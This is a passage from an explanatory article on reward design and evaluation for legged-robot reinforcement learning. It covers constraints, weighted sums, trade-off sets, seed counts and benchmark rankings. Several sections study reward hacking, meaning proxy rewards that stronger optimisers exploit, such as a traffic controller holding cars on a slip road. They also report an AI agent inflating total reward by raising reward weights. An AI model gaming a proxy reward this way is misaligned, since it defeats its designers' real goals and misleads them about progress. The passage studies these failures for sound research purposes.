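| Temporal γ-indifference | When the same step comes before two possible futures, scale the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

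When all five hold, the value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Some requirements on the designer's list violate these conditions. Completeness fails if nobody can say how much comfort is worth a given risk of falling, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals that can't be compared in this way. Continuity fails if the designer would accept no chance of injury, however small, in exchange for faster walking. However, anyone who lets a walking robot near people accepts some risk of injury, so their actual choices may satisfy continuity even if they would never say how much risk they would accept for faster walking.

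Limits on an average break independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, and the safety limit of 25 violations per episode from earlier gives a concrete one. Let C be a cautious gait with a return of 2,000 and no violations:

| Controller | Average return | Average violations | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 20 | Yes |
| B | 4,000 | 40 | No |
| A in half the episodes, C in the rest | 2,500 | 10 | Yes |
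| B in half the episodes, C in the rest | 3,000 | 20 | Yes |

Suppose a designer prefers controller A to controller B because B breaks a limit. When each is mixed with a third controller, C, in the same proportion, the designer prefers the mixture containing B. No single reward can produce this reversal.

Constrained training adjusts the penalty for each violation. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why a fixed penalty doesn't solve the problem, even at the right value. For the earlier robot, whose fast gait breaks the speed limit on every step and whose slow gait never does, the best controller within the limit uses the fast gait 2.5 per cent of the time. At a penalty of 3 per violation, every mixture of the two gaits scores the same, including running fast all the time. At any other penalty, one of the two gaits scores higher than every mixture.

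A single score can more easily reflect a preference for reliable controllers. The first section compared a steady walker with one that sometimes falls early, and both had the same expected return. The average square root of the return is 54.8 for the steady walker and 53.4 for the other, so scoring the square root would favour the steady one. To turn this score into a reward for each step, the designer has to include the running total of reward in the state.

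A single number can therefore express much of the list, if the state includes enough history and the designer can say how much of one thing is worth how much of another. The theorem doesn't supply those trade-offs. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. The designer has to settle those preferences before choosing the numbers.

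### What weighted sums miss

Nearly all reward formulas for walking robots are weighted sums. If the weights are fixed, maximizing the sum is ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes.

Suppose a robot has three gaits, and each run scores between 0 and 1 for speed and for comfort:

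| Gait | Speed | Comfort | Total with equal weights | Total with 0.7 on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Let $w$ be the weight on speed and $1-w$ the weight on comfort. The fast gait scores $w$, the gentle one $1-w$, and the middle one always 0.45. Since

$$\max(w,\,1-w)\ \ge\ 0.5\ >\ 0.45,$$

one of the extremes always wins. On a graph of speed against comfort, the middle gait lies below the straight line joining the other two, which is the kind of compromise that Vamplew and colleagues say weights cannot reach.

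If the designer instead asks for the fastest gait with a comfort score of at least 0.4, the fast gait fails and the middle one is the best choice. But the limit has to apply to every run. If it applied only to the average, the robot could use the fast gait in 60 per cent of runs and the gentle one in 40 per cent. Its average comfort would be 0.4 and its average speed 0.6, which is faster than the middle gait, but passengers on the fast runs would still have a rough ride.

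Scoring each run by the lower of its two values would also select the middle gait, which would get 0.45 while the others would get 0. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums, but another single-number formula might work.

Even when weights can produce a compromise, they may be hard to set. If the middle gait scored 0.55 on both measures, it would have the highest total score for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55. Raising the weight on speed from 0.54 to 0.56 would then switch the robot from a balanced gait to the roughest one. Linear systems with quadratic costs, the setting of LQR, don't have this problem, because their trade-off curves have no dents or corners, so the best compromise shifts gradually with the weights.

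### Limits, strict priority and trade-off sets

Applied to the three gaits in the table, the main ways of combining requirements give different answers:

| Method | Gait chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fast or gentle, depending on the weights |
| Comfort of at least 0.4 in every run, then speed | Middle |
| Strict priority for speed | Fast |
| Strict priority for comfort | Gentle |
| Trade-off set | All three, for a person to choose from |

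Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic ordering, a less important requirement only breaks ties on a more important one. Vamplew and colleagues observe that no single number can represent this ordering, which is true when the quantities vary continuously. If preventing falls comes first, even a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of a fall must outweigh any gain in speed. But for any finite weight on falls, some cuts are so small that a gain in speed would outweigh them. If the designer only counts whole falls in a fixed test, a large enough weight works.

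Formulas meant to give some requirements strict priority also need checking, because they can rank results in the wrong order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas, and marks each of five primary and four secondary requirements as met or not met. Its published formula counts only the primary requirements met if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all the requirements met. An idea that meets all nine therefore scores 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary requirements scores 7. Weighting each primary requirement at 5 and each secondary one at 1 would avoid this, because all four secondary requirements together would add less to the score than one primary requirement.

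A *trade-off set*, or Pareto front, contains every controller for which no other controller is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A gait with scores of 0.4 and 0.4 would not belong to the set above, because the middle gait is better on both. The designer builds such a set by training controllers under many settings and discarding those that another beats in this way. Varying only the weights would miss the middle gait, so it is better to vary the limits as well.

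Vamplew and colleagues recommend showing people the whole set of controllers. They argue that the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not the people who should decide how much travel time is worth a given risk of harm. They propose that someone pick a controller from the set, review how it behaves in use and change the choice if necessary. This works well for two or three measures. With ten, few controllers beat another on every measure, so the set may exclude almost nothing unless the designer applies some limits first.

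### Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

Whichever method the designer chooses, the measured quantities remain proxies. A proxy can rank ordinary controllers well and still mislead. Suppose a robot can stumble, walk or run:

| Behaviour | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stumble | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 5 | 9 |
| Run | 10 | 10 |
| Run in 60% of episodes, stumble in 40% | 6 | 6 |

The proxy ranks the three pure behaviours correctly, but switching from walking to the mixture raises the proxy from 5 to 6 and lowers the true value from 9 to 6.

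Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true return. They proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies, such as the first three rows above, other unhackable proxies exist.

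The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may never make that change. In the table, the policy with the highest proxy score, which always runs, is also truly the best.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) use a definition of reward hacking that depends on the result of training. They start from a reference policy, such as a designer's existing controller. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the situations that this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leads to a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

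A short calculation shows how a good correlation can fail. Measure both rewards in standard deviations over the reference policy's experience, and let their correlation be $\rho$. Then

$$\text{true reward}=\rho\times\text{proxy}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\times q,$$

where $q$ stands for everything in the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. With $\rho=0.8$, the factor on $q$ is 0.6. If training raises the proxy by 2 and lowers $q$ by 1, the true reward rises by $1.6-0.6=1.0$. If it lowers $q$ by 3, the true reward falls by 0.2, and the robot is worse than before training.

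More optimisation makes the bad case more likely for two reasons. First, a controller early in training can improve everything at once in many ways, such as by learning not to fall. Once it has made those improvements, the remaining ways to raise the proxy more often make something else worse. Second, a stronger method also finds behaviours far from those that produced the correlation. Among ordinary HalfCheetah gaits, higher speed may well go with better coordination, but that is not evidence that it does so in cartwheels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a new policy for visiting situations that the reference policy rarely meets. This also discourages a good gait that looks very different from the old one.

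In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which Bora cites, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the effect of capability directly. They gave learning systems faulty proxy rewards and varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. More capable systems often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

In one traffic task, the aim was short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Larger networks learned to hold cars on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down. If one car is stationary and nineteen travel at 30 metres per second, the average is 28.5, which is higher than if all twenty slow to 25 to let each other in. Where such a change in behaviour was abrupt, tests on slightly weaker systems would have given little warning.

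None of this work tested legged robots. Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem about rewards in general. Pan and colleagues used traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game, and Laidlaw and colleagues used several similar tasks and a language model. For walking robots, the evidence consists of individual cases such as the cartwheels and the rolling humanoid. These cases fit the pattern, but nobody in these studies kept a faulty reward fixed while varying how capable a walker's learning method was.

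### Many reward terms or few

Researchers who build legged robots disagree about how many of the requirements belong in the reward. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that the traditional approach often uses more than twenty terms, including penalties for posture, joint positions and foot placement. They object that so many terms are hard to tune. Trying every combination of three values per weight would take 6,561 training runs for eight weights and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Nobody tries every combination, but a designer with twenty weights explores a far smaller share of them.

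The alternative is to use a few reward terms and vary the training conditions more. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017) is an early example, carried out entirely in simulation. Its robots earned reward mainly for forward speed on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and rough ground. They learned to jump, crouch and turn without any reward for those skills, and a planar walker cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. In some tests, training on hurdles also helped robots cope with changes in friction, slope or motor strength.

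The humanoid was less successful. Its reward per step was

$$r=\min(v_x,4)-0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05\,y^2-0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2+0.02,$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its forward and sideways speeds, $y$ is its distance from the centre of the track and $u$ is the set of motor commands. The cap on rewarded speed was usually 4 metres per second. The survival bonus of 0.02 is worth only 2 centimetres per second of speed, compared with 4 metres per second on Gym's Humanoid, so this robot had little to gain by standing still. But nothing in the formula describes posture. Heess and colleagues report that the humanoid tended to exploit gaps in the task or get stuck in local optima, with odd-looking gaits that differed between random seeds. Some of the odd gaits performed as well as the others. Difficult terrain had taught the robots to get past obstacles, but it didn't give the humanoid a reason to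 move normally.

Seo and colleagues applied the approach to real humanoids, using a reward with fewer than ten terms. They trained a controller in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. During training they varied the ground, friction, mass, motor response and delay, and pushed the robot every few seconds. They then ran the controllers on two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. In a separate experiment with more computing power and a reward for imitating recorded motion, a G1 completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. Their videos show that a short reward can produce a working humanoid controller, but they don't establish how reliable it is, because the paper gives no success rates for the hardware.

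Even this short reward covers more than the task of following the commanded speed. It also covers foot height, foot angle and spacing, posture, an upright torso, survival and smooth commands. Seo and colleagues handle several other requirements outside the reward. An episode ends if anything other than a foot touches the ground. Each joint's limits determine the range of commands it can receive. Mirrored training data encourages a symmetrical gait. The designer still has to consider these requirements, but has fewer weights to tune.

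Another option is to keep the extra terms but change their form. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid with eight basic terms, only two of which described the task. They then added hints about posture, height and joint position in two ways. The ordinary way rewards good posture, $\Phi(s)$, at every step. The *potential-based* way rewards only improvements in posture, and over an episode these add up to

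$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

A robot that stands upright for 1,000 steps earns no more from the potential-based hint than one that straightens up at the end. In theory, with the right discounting, such hints don't change which policy is best. Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the hint because including it made training unstable, so this guarantee no longer strictly holds. The hints sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive to the choice of weights.

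Evidence from real robots supports both sides, for different requirements. Van Marum and colleagues made their humanoid withstand long pushes by changing the training conditions while keeping the same reward. For aibo, an extra penalty made walking quieter. Training on more varied ground would not have done this, since a noisy robot can cross such ground too. Neither study compared a long reward with a short one on the same hardware, and Seo and colleagues compared only learning methods that all use the short reward.

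How to handle a requirement probably depends on whether neglecting it already lowers the robot's reward in the training conditions. When it does, as with balance, training in harder and more varied conditions may be enough. Otherwise, as with noise, wear or a passenger's comfort, the designer has to add a reward term or a limit.

### Deciding where each requirement belongs

For a walking robot that carries a passenger, a designer might divide the work like this:

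| Requirement | In training | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed | Weight | Largest error during long runs |
| Energy | Weight on mechanical power | Battery current on the real robot |
| Wear | Weight on changes in the command | Gear temperature and inspection |
| Joint limits | Limit at every step, with capped commands | Count of steps spent at a limit |
| Comfort | Limit on weighted acceleration in every run | Ratings from passengers |
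| Surviving pushes | Varied pushes | Longer pushes and an adversary |
| Model errors | Varied mass and friction | Values outside the training range |

The independent checks use different measurements from those in training because a controller may satisfy a training measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. The microphone test on aibo was a check of this kind.

The whole procedure might go as follows:

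1. For each requirement, write down how to measure it and what result would be unacceptable, before training anything.
2. Ask how much of each requirement you would give up for a gain in another. If you can name a rate over the whole range that the robot is likely to reach, use a weight. If there is a level beyond which no gain would compensate, set a limit there.
3. For each limit, decide whether it applies to the average, to every episode or to every step. Where a simple program can enforce it, such as by capping a command, don't rely on learning alone.
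4. Where neglecting a requirement already costs reward, try more varied conditions before adding another term.
5. Keep at least one check for each important requirement out of training. Anything the simulator can't reproduce, such as a passenger's opinion, belongs here from the start.
6. Train controllers under several weights and limits, reject those that break a limit and compare the rest as a trade-off set. Ten settings of one limit and ten of another make 100 runs, or about 25 hours at Seo and colleagues' training speed.
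7. Save one check for the final choice. If an unsuitable controller has a 5 per cent chance of passing a check by luck, then among 20 unsuitable controllers there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.
8. If the chosen controller fails a check, change the training to address that requirement, and find a new check for it before testing again.

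## Using benchmark scores to compare methods

Controlling a simulated HalfCheetah has no practical use in itself. The defence of such simple benchmarks is that a score too crude for judging one controller can still rank learning methods, as long as the methods would rank in the same order on real problems. Simple tasks also take little computation, so researchers can repeat the training often enough to see how much the results depend on luck, as Mania and colleagues did with 100 random seeds.

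### Do rankings carry over to other tasks?

The best evidence for this defence comes from image recognition, where researchers compared models for years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures change even between similar datasets, while the order of the models mostly stays the same. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in every other way. The main models kept the same ranking when they were retrained on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore argues that ImageNet scores are stronger evidence of how models rank than of how many errors a model will make on other data.

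In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran a similar check on Hopper, the one-legged robot. They required only that a method that does well on one benchmark task also do well on others with a similar robot and goal. Gym and the Control Suite both have a Hopper task. The Control Suite's robot has one more torso link and one more motor, and after a fall it gets no reward for the rest of the episode. In Gym, a fall ends the episode, so they also used a version without this rule to test its effect.

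Researchers trained soft actor-critic, MBPO and ALM with 30 random seeds each. Soft actor-critic learns directly from experience, while the other two also learn a model of the robot's motion.

| Method | Gym | Gym without early ending | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Solves the task | About the same | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good or better | About the same | No reward |

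A researcher who chose a method by its Gym score might have picked one of the two that learned nothing on the Control Suite. The early ending explains only part of the reversal, since removing it hurt MBPO but not the others. The extra joint or the scarcer reward may explain the rest, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

The fourth method, DIAYN, learns skills without any task reward. The controller receives a skill number, a second network predicts that number from the robot's behaviour, and the controller earns reward when the prediction is right. In the original Gym experiments, Hopper learned a variety of moving skills. On the Control Suite, it went straight into a fixed pose and stayed there. Different poses are easy for the second network to tell apart, and a robot lying folded on the floor can hold one for the rest of the episode. In Gym, the fall would have ended the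 episode, so the skills that DIAYN became known for depended partly on the benchmark's rule for ending episodes.

The DIAYN evidence is weaker than the rest, because Voelcker and colleagues judged the skills by eye and show 8 of the 20 from one run. The main comparison is also limited, because researchers had developed all four methods on Gym and Voelcker and colleagues kept the published settings. Moderate retuning didn't fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM, but a longer search for settings might have. The result isn't evidence against learned models in general, since TD-MPC2 also learns one and does well on the Control Suite's Hopper.

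Results from one robot can't show how often rankings change. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods that learn from recordings instead of trial and error. Across 162,864 controllers trained on 114 datasets, no method ranked first on every dataset. Groups of tasks as large as the established benchmarks gave conflicting rankings. Rankings may be more consistent across image datasets because those all pose much the same problem, while control tasks differ in how soon an untrained controller finds any reward.

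The case for simple benchmarks is therefore much weaker for control than for images. A designer can still learn something from a benchmark whose robot, fall rule and reward resemble their own. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) treats the Control Suite tasks as entry-level exercises for learning the software and has separate tasks for models of commercial legged robots.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

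Even on a single task, one method may outscore another by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two studies that drew attention to this problem. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained several methods on MuJoCo tasks. They changed only the random seed between runs of the same method and got learning curves that didn't overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that useless changes looked helpful about half the time when scores were compared using five runs per game on a set of Atari video games.

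If two methods are equally good and any lead counts as a win, then by symmetry the newer one wins about half the time, however many seeds each gets. Reporting an interval around each score lets readers ignore leads that are small compared with the uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by redrawing the recorded scores at random many times and recalculating the average each time. When they allowed for uncertainty, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

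The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true difference between two methods is $\Delta$, each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on training language models, applies this calculation to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, and a 2-point gain needs about 99. With a standard deviation of 800 points, typical of the smoothing experiments on simulated walkers, detecting a difference of 400 points takes 63 seeds per method.

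In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty in the average score depends on the number of seeds. They trained safe-learning methods with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks, including several with walking robots. With two seeds, the 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the average score. It narrowed to ±40 per cent with three seeds and ±22 per cent with five, then more slowly. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. The researchers used ten seeds for most of their experiments.

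Among other recent papers, *RL-IF* (2026) uses at least three seeds, *CIG* (2026) five and *XQCfD* (2026) ten. By the formula above, a difference between two methods must be about 1.25 standard deviations to be detected reliably with ten seeds per method, and about 2.3 with three. Three seeds can be enough to show that one method works and another fails completely, but not to rank two good ones.

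### Uncertainty is not the same as spread

An interval around the average score shows how precisely researchers know that average. The interval shrinks as they add seeds, but the differences between controllers trained with different seeds remain. A designer who will train a controller only once needs to know about those differences. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers often report the interval and neglect the differences between controllers.

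Researchers trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About two thirds of the score distributions were clearly not bell-shaped. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, but the usual band of one standard deviation around the average didn't include them. In a simplified example where 30 per cent of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the average is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. The band therefore runs from 193 to 927, which leaves out every failure and extends beyond the best score.

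Agarwal and colleagues prefer the *interquartile mean*, which averages the scores that remain after discarding the top and bottom quarters. This makes it less sensitive to a few outlier runs, which is useful when ranking methods. But if a quarter of the runs on a single task fail, the average excludes all the failures.

Tanaka and Mahmood instead report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They also compared four methods on the 48 Control Suite tasks. These figures describe the last 100,000 training steps, as percentages of the highest possible score:

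| | PPO | Soft actor-critic | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median run | 30 | 32 | 49 | 50 |
| 5th percentile | 21 | 26 | 42 | 39 |
| Range from 5th to 95th percentile (21 tasks) | 33 | 25 | 11 | 17 |

TD-MPC2 has a slightly higher median, but TD-MPC's bad runs score higher than TD-MPC2's. Someone who can do only one training run might reasonably prefer TD-MPC, the older method. The range covers only 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out tasks on which at least one method almost always did badly, because runs that all fail have very similar scores. Percentiles also need many runs, because with five seeds the 5th percentile is close to the worst score.

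### Tuning can decide the winner

Every learning method has settings, such as how far each update may change the controller. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one such setting from 0.3 to 0.1 for three methods based on PPO. On a task where a robot pushes a block, their rewards rose to about 81, from between 25 and 34, and they overtook FOCOPS, which had been ahead. Omi and colleagues found that tuning reversed the order of two well-known methods, IQL and BCQ, over 49 datasets. When a carefully tuned new method is compared with an old one on default settings, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the tuning.

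Tuning also favors lucky runs. Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings with one run each, and none of them makes a difference. The best run will still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With the standard deviation of 800 used above, that is an apparent gain of 2,000 points. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for better spacecraft controllers. To avoid being misled by luck, the agent reruns a promising result with new seeds and reports the average of the reruns, not the best run. It accepts the result only if this average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the seed noise and every rerun stays within the safety limit.

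To find out whether settings suit only the tasks used for tuning, researchers need to test them on other tasks, not just with new seeds. The Hopper study was in effect such a test, since the settings came from Gym and the Control Suite was new. Seen this way, MBPO and ALM did badly at working on a new robot without much adjustment, which a benchmark should measure.

A designer with time to tune for one robot may care less about this. They need to know how many training runs the tuning took, including abandoned ones. A method that scores 5 per cent higher after 500 tuning runs may be a worse choice than one that needs ten.

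The ranking can also depend on whether researchers measure training in simulated experience or in hours. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared PPO, soft actor-critic and TD-MPC2 on 18 tasks with six seeds. PPO generally needed more simulated experience than the other two, but it can use many copies of the simulator at once and often reached a competitive score in fewer hours. The paper's graphs against training time highlight the best of the six runs, while those against experience show the average. Highlighting the best run helps a method whose scores vary widely between runs, as PPO's did in Tanaka and Mahmood's results, but it is a fair choice for someone who can train six controllers and keep one.

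### Returns from different reward weights

Comparing methods by their benchmark scores assumes that every method is scored with the same formula. Doubling every weight in a reward doubles the return without changing which controller is best. Changing only some of the weights is more confusing, because it may change both the scale of the return and the best behaviour.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* describes more than 70 experiments on a four-legged robot, which an AI agent ran while a person set the general direction. At one stage the agent raised the reward weights for following the commanded speed and turning rate from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5. The total reward rose by about a third, from about 116 to about 155, but this doesn't show that the robot moved better, because both weights had grown by a factor of 1.4. If tracking had supplied the whole reward, the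 same behaviour would have scored about 162 under the new weights.

A later pair of runs makes the point more clearly:

| Tracking weights | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 and 3.5 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 8.0 and 4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The run with 21 more points of reward followed its commands less accurately, so the extra reward was not a sign of better tracking. The difference in error is small, and another seed might reverse it. The study reports reproducing the better result five times on different graphics cards, but the repeats it lists match to the last digit. They probably used the same seed, in which case they show that the software is repeatable but not how much the result varies between seeds.

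Researchers can compare two controllers trained with different reward weights by scoring both with one fixed formula, as Reda and colleagues did when they varied the survival bonus. They can also compare quantities that don't depend on the weights, such as velocity error and the share of episodes with a fall.

### Judging rewards that a program writes

Language models can now write reward formulas from a description such as "walk forward with a trot gait". Each candidate controller has its own formula, so the returns have no common scale. One such system, presented in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), trains a controller on each formula, uses a video model to describe how the robot moves, and writes the next formula based on that description.

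To compare ROOT with five other systems, Sadikoglu and colleagues left the generated rewards out of the evaluation. They calculated task measures from the simulator's record of the robot's motion. For the trot, the measure multiplies scores for survival, speed tracking, the timing of foot contacts and smoothness. Three other video models, which had played no part in the search, rated posture and coordination from 1 to 5. For three of the seven tasks, people also compared pairs of videos without knowing which system had produced them. Some of the results disagree:

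| Task | System | Task measure | Video rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot trotting | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| | Eureka | 79.6% | 4.67 |
| | LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 |
| Ant walking sideways like a crab | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |
| | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |

The video models rated LAPP's trot fairly good, but it scored zero on the task measure. That measure multiplies its parts together, so a zero on any one part makes the whole score zero. On the crab walk, Text2Reward matched the intended foot contacts more often than ROOT, but the video models rated ROOT higher. People also preferred ROOT to the other systems as a group. Foot contacts don't measure posture or style, and a video model can miss the timing of the feet, so each measure catches some errors that the other misses.

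The panel's ratings are not completely independent of the training. ROOT's search uses a video model's comments and picks the final controller by how well the described motion matches the request, which is close to what the panel rates. The task measures are less vulnerable to this problem. The three seeds that Sadikoglu and colleagues report are test runs of one selected controller, so they don't show whether a second search would succeed.

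### Predictive control and reinforcement learning on one robot

Several separate tests can also make it harder to name a winner. In *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025), both kinds of controller made a simulated Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. The learned controller used PPO, and the predictive one planned by trying out random command sequences. Akki and Chen increased the pushes on each robot until its body touched the ground:

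| Test | Reinforcement learning | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Push limit, forwards | 520 N | 260 N |
| Push limit, backwards | 950 N | 330 N |
| Push limit, to one side | 210 N | 290 N |
| Push limit, to the other side | 250 N | 340 N |
| Cost of transport | 1.77 | 2.99 |
| After the body touches the ground | Struggles to continue | Gets up and walks on |

Akki and Chen conclude that the learned controller generally resists larger disturbances. Its limit averages 483 newtons over the four directions, compared with 305 for predictive control. In the weakest direction, though, predictive control withstands 260 newtons and the learned controller only 210. Predictive control also recovers better after a failure, while the learned controller uses 41 per cent less energy for the distance covered. Which is better depends on whether the robot is more likely to be pushed sideways or to run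 out of battery.

Some of these figures are doubtful. A backward push of only 150 newtons brought the learned robot close to failure, with its base just touching the ground, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 950 newtons. The two sideways limits should be nearly equal for a symmetrical robot, but they differ by 40 or 50 newtons, so smaller differences between the controllers mean little. Akki and Chen tested slippery and uneven ground only with the learned controller. It slowed down on both, but their tests don't show whether the other controller would have done better.

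The study also reports no repeated training with different seeds. It therefore compares two individual controllers and provides weak evidence about reinforcement learning and predictive control as methods. Another PPO run might use the leg joints differently and have a different weak side.

### A model results table

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting task performance, uncertainty, safety violations, robustness, failures and the resources used in training, as well as reward. For a walking robot, a results table should also separate the method's results from those of the controller that someone will install. The following example uses invented figures for a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second. The method produced 20 controllers from 20 seeds, and two never learned to walk.

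| Measure | Median of 20 seeds | 5th to 95th percentile | Chosen controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, with a fixed formula (maximum 1,000) | 880 | 150 to 930 | 915 |
| Task success: episodes without a fall and within 0.1 m/s of the command | 93% | 0 to 98% | 97% |
| Robustness: largest push survived from every direction | 35 N·s | 0 to 52 N·s | 45 N·s |
| Robustness: falls with a torso 30% heavier than any in training | 12% | 4 to 100% | 6% |
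| Violations: steps per episode beyond a joint limit | 4 | 0 to 60 | 2 |
| Violations: the same, in the worst 5% of episodes | 30 | 3 to 400 | 15 |
| Smoothness: average squared change in the commands | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Energy: cost of transport (18 seeds that walked) | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.8 |

The text beside the table should give the version of the reward formula, the number of tuning runs and the tasks used for them, and how much experience and how many hours each training run took. The figures in the last column should come from new episodes, not the ones used to choose the controller. A downloaded copy of the chosen controller succeeds in 97 per cent of episodes, but training a new one with the same method has about a one-in-ten chance of producing a robot that can't walk.
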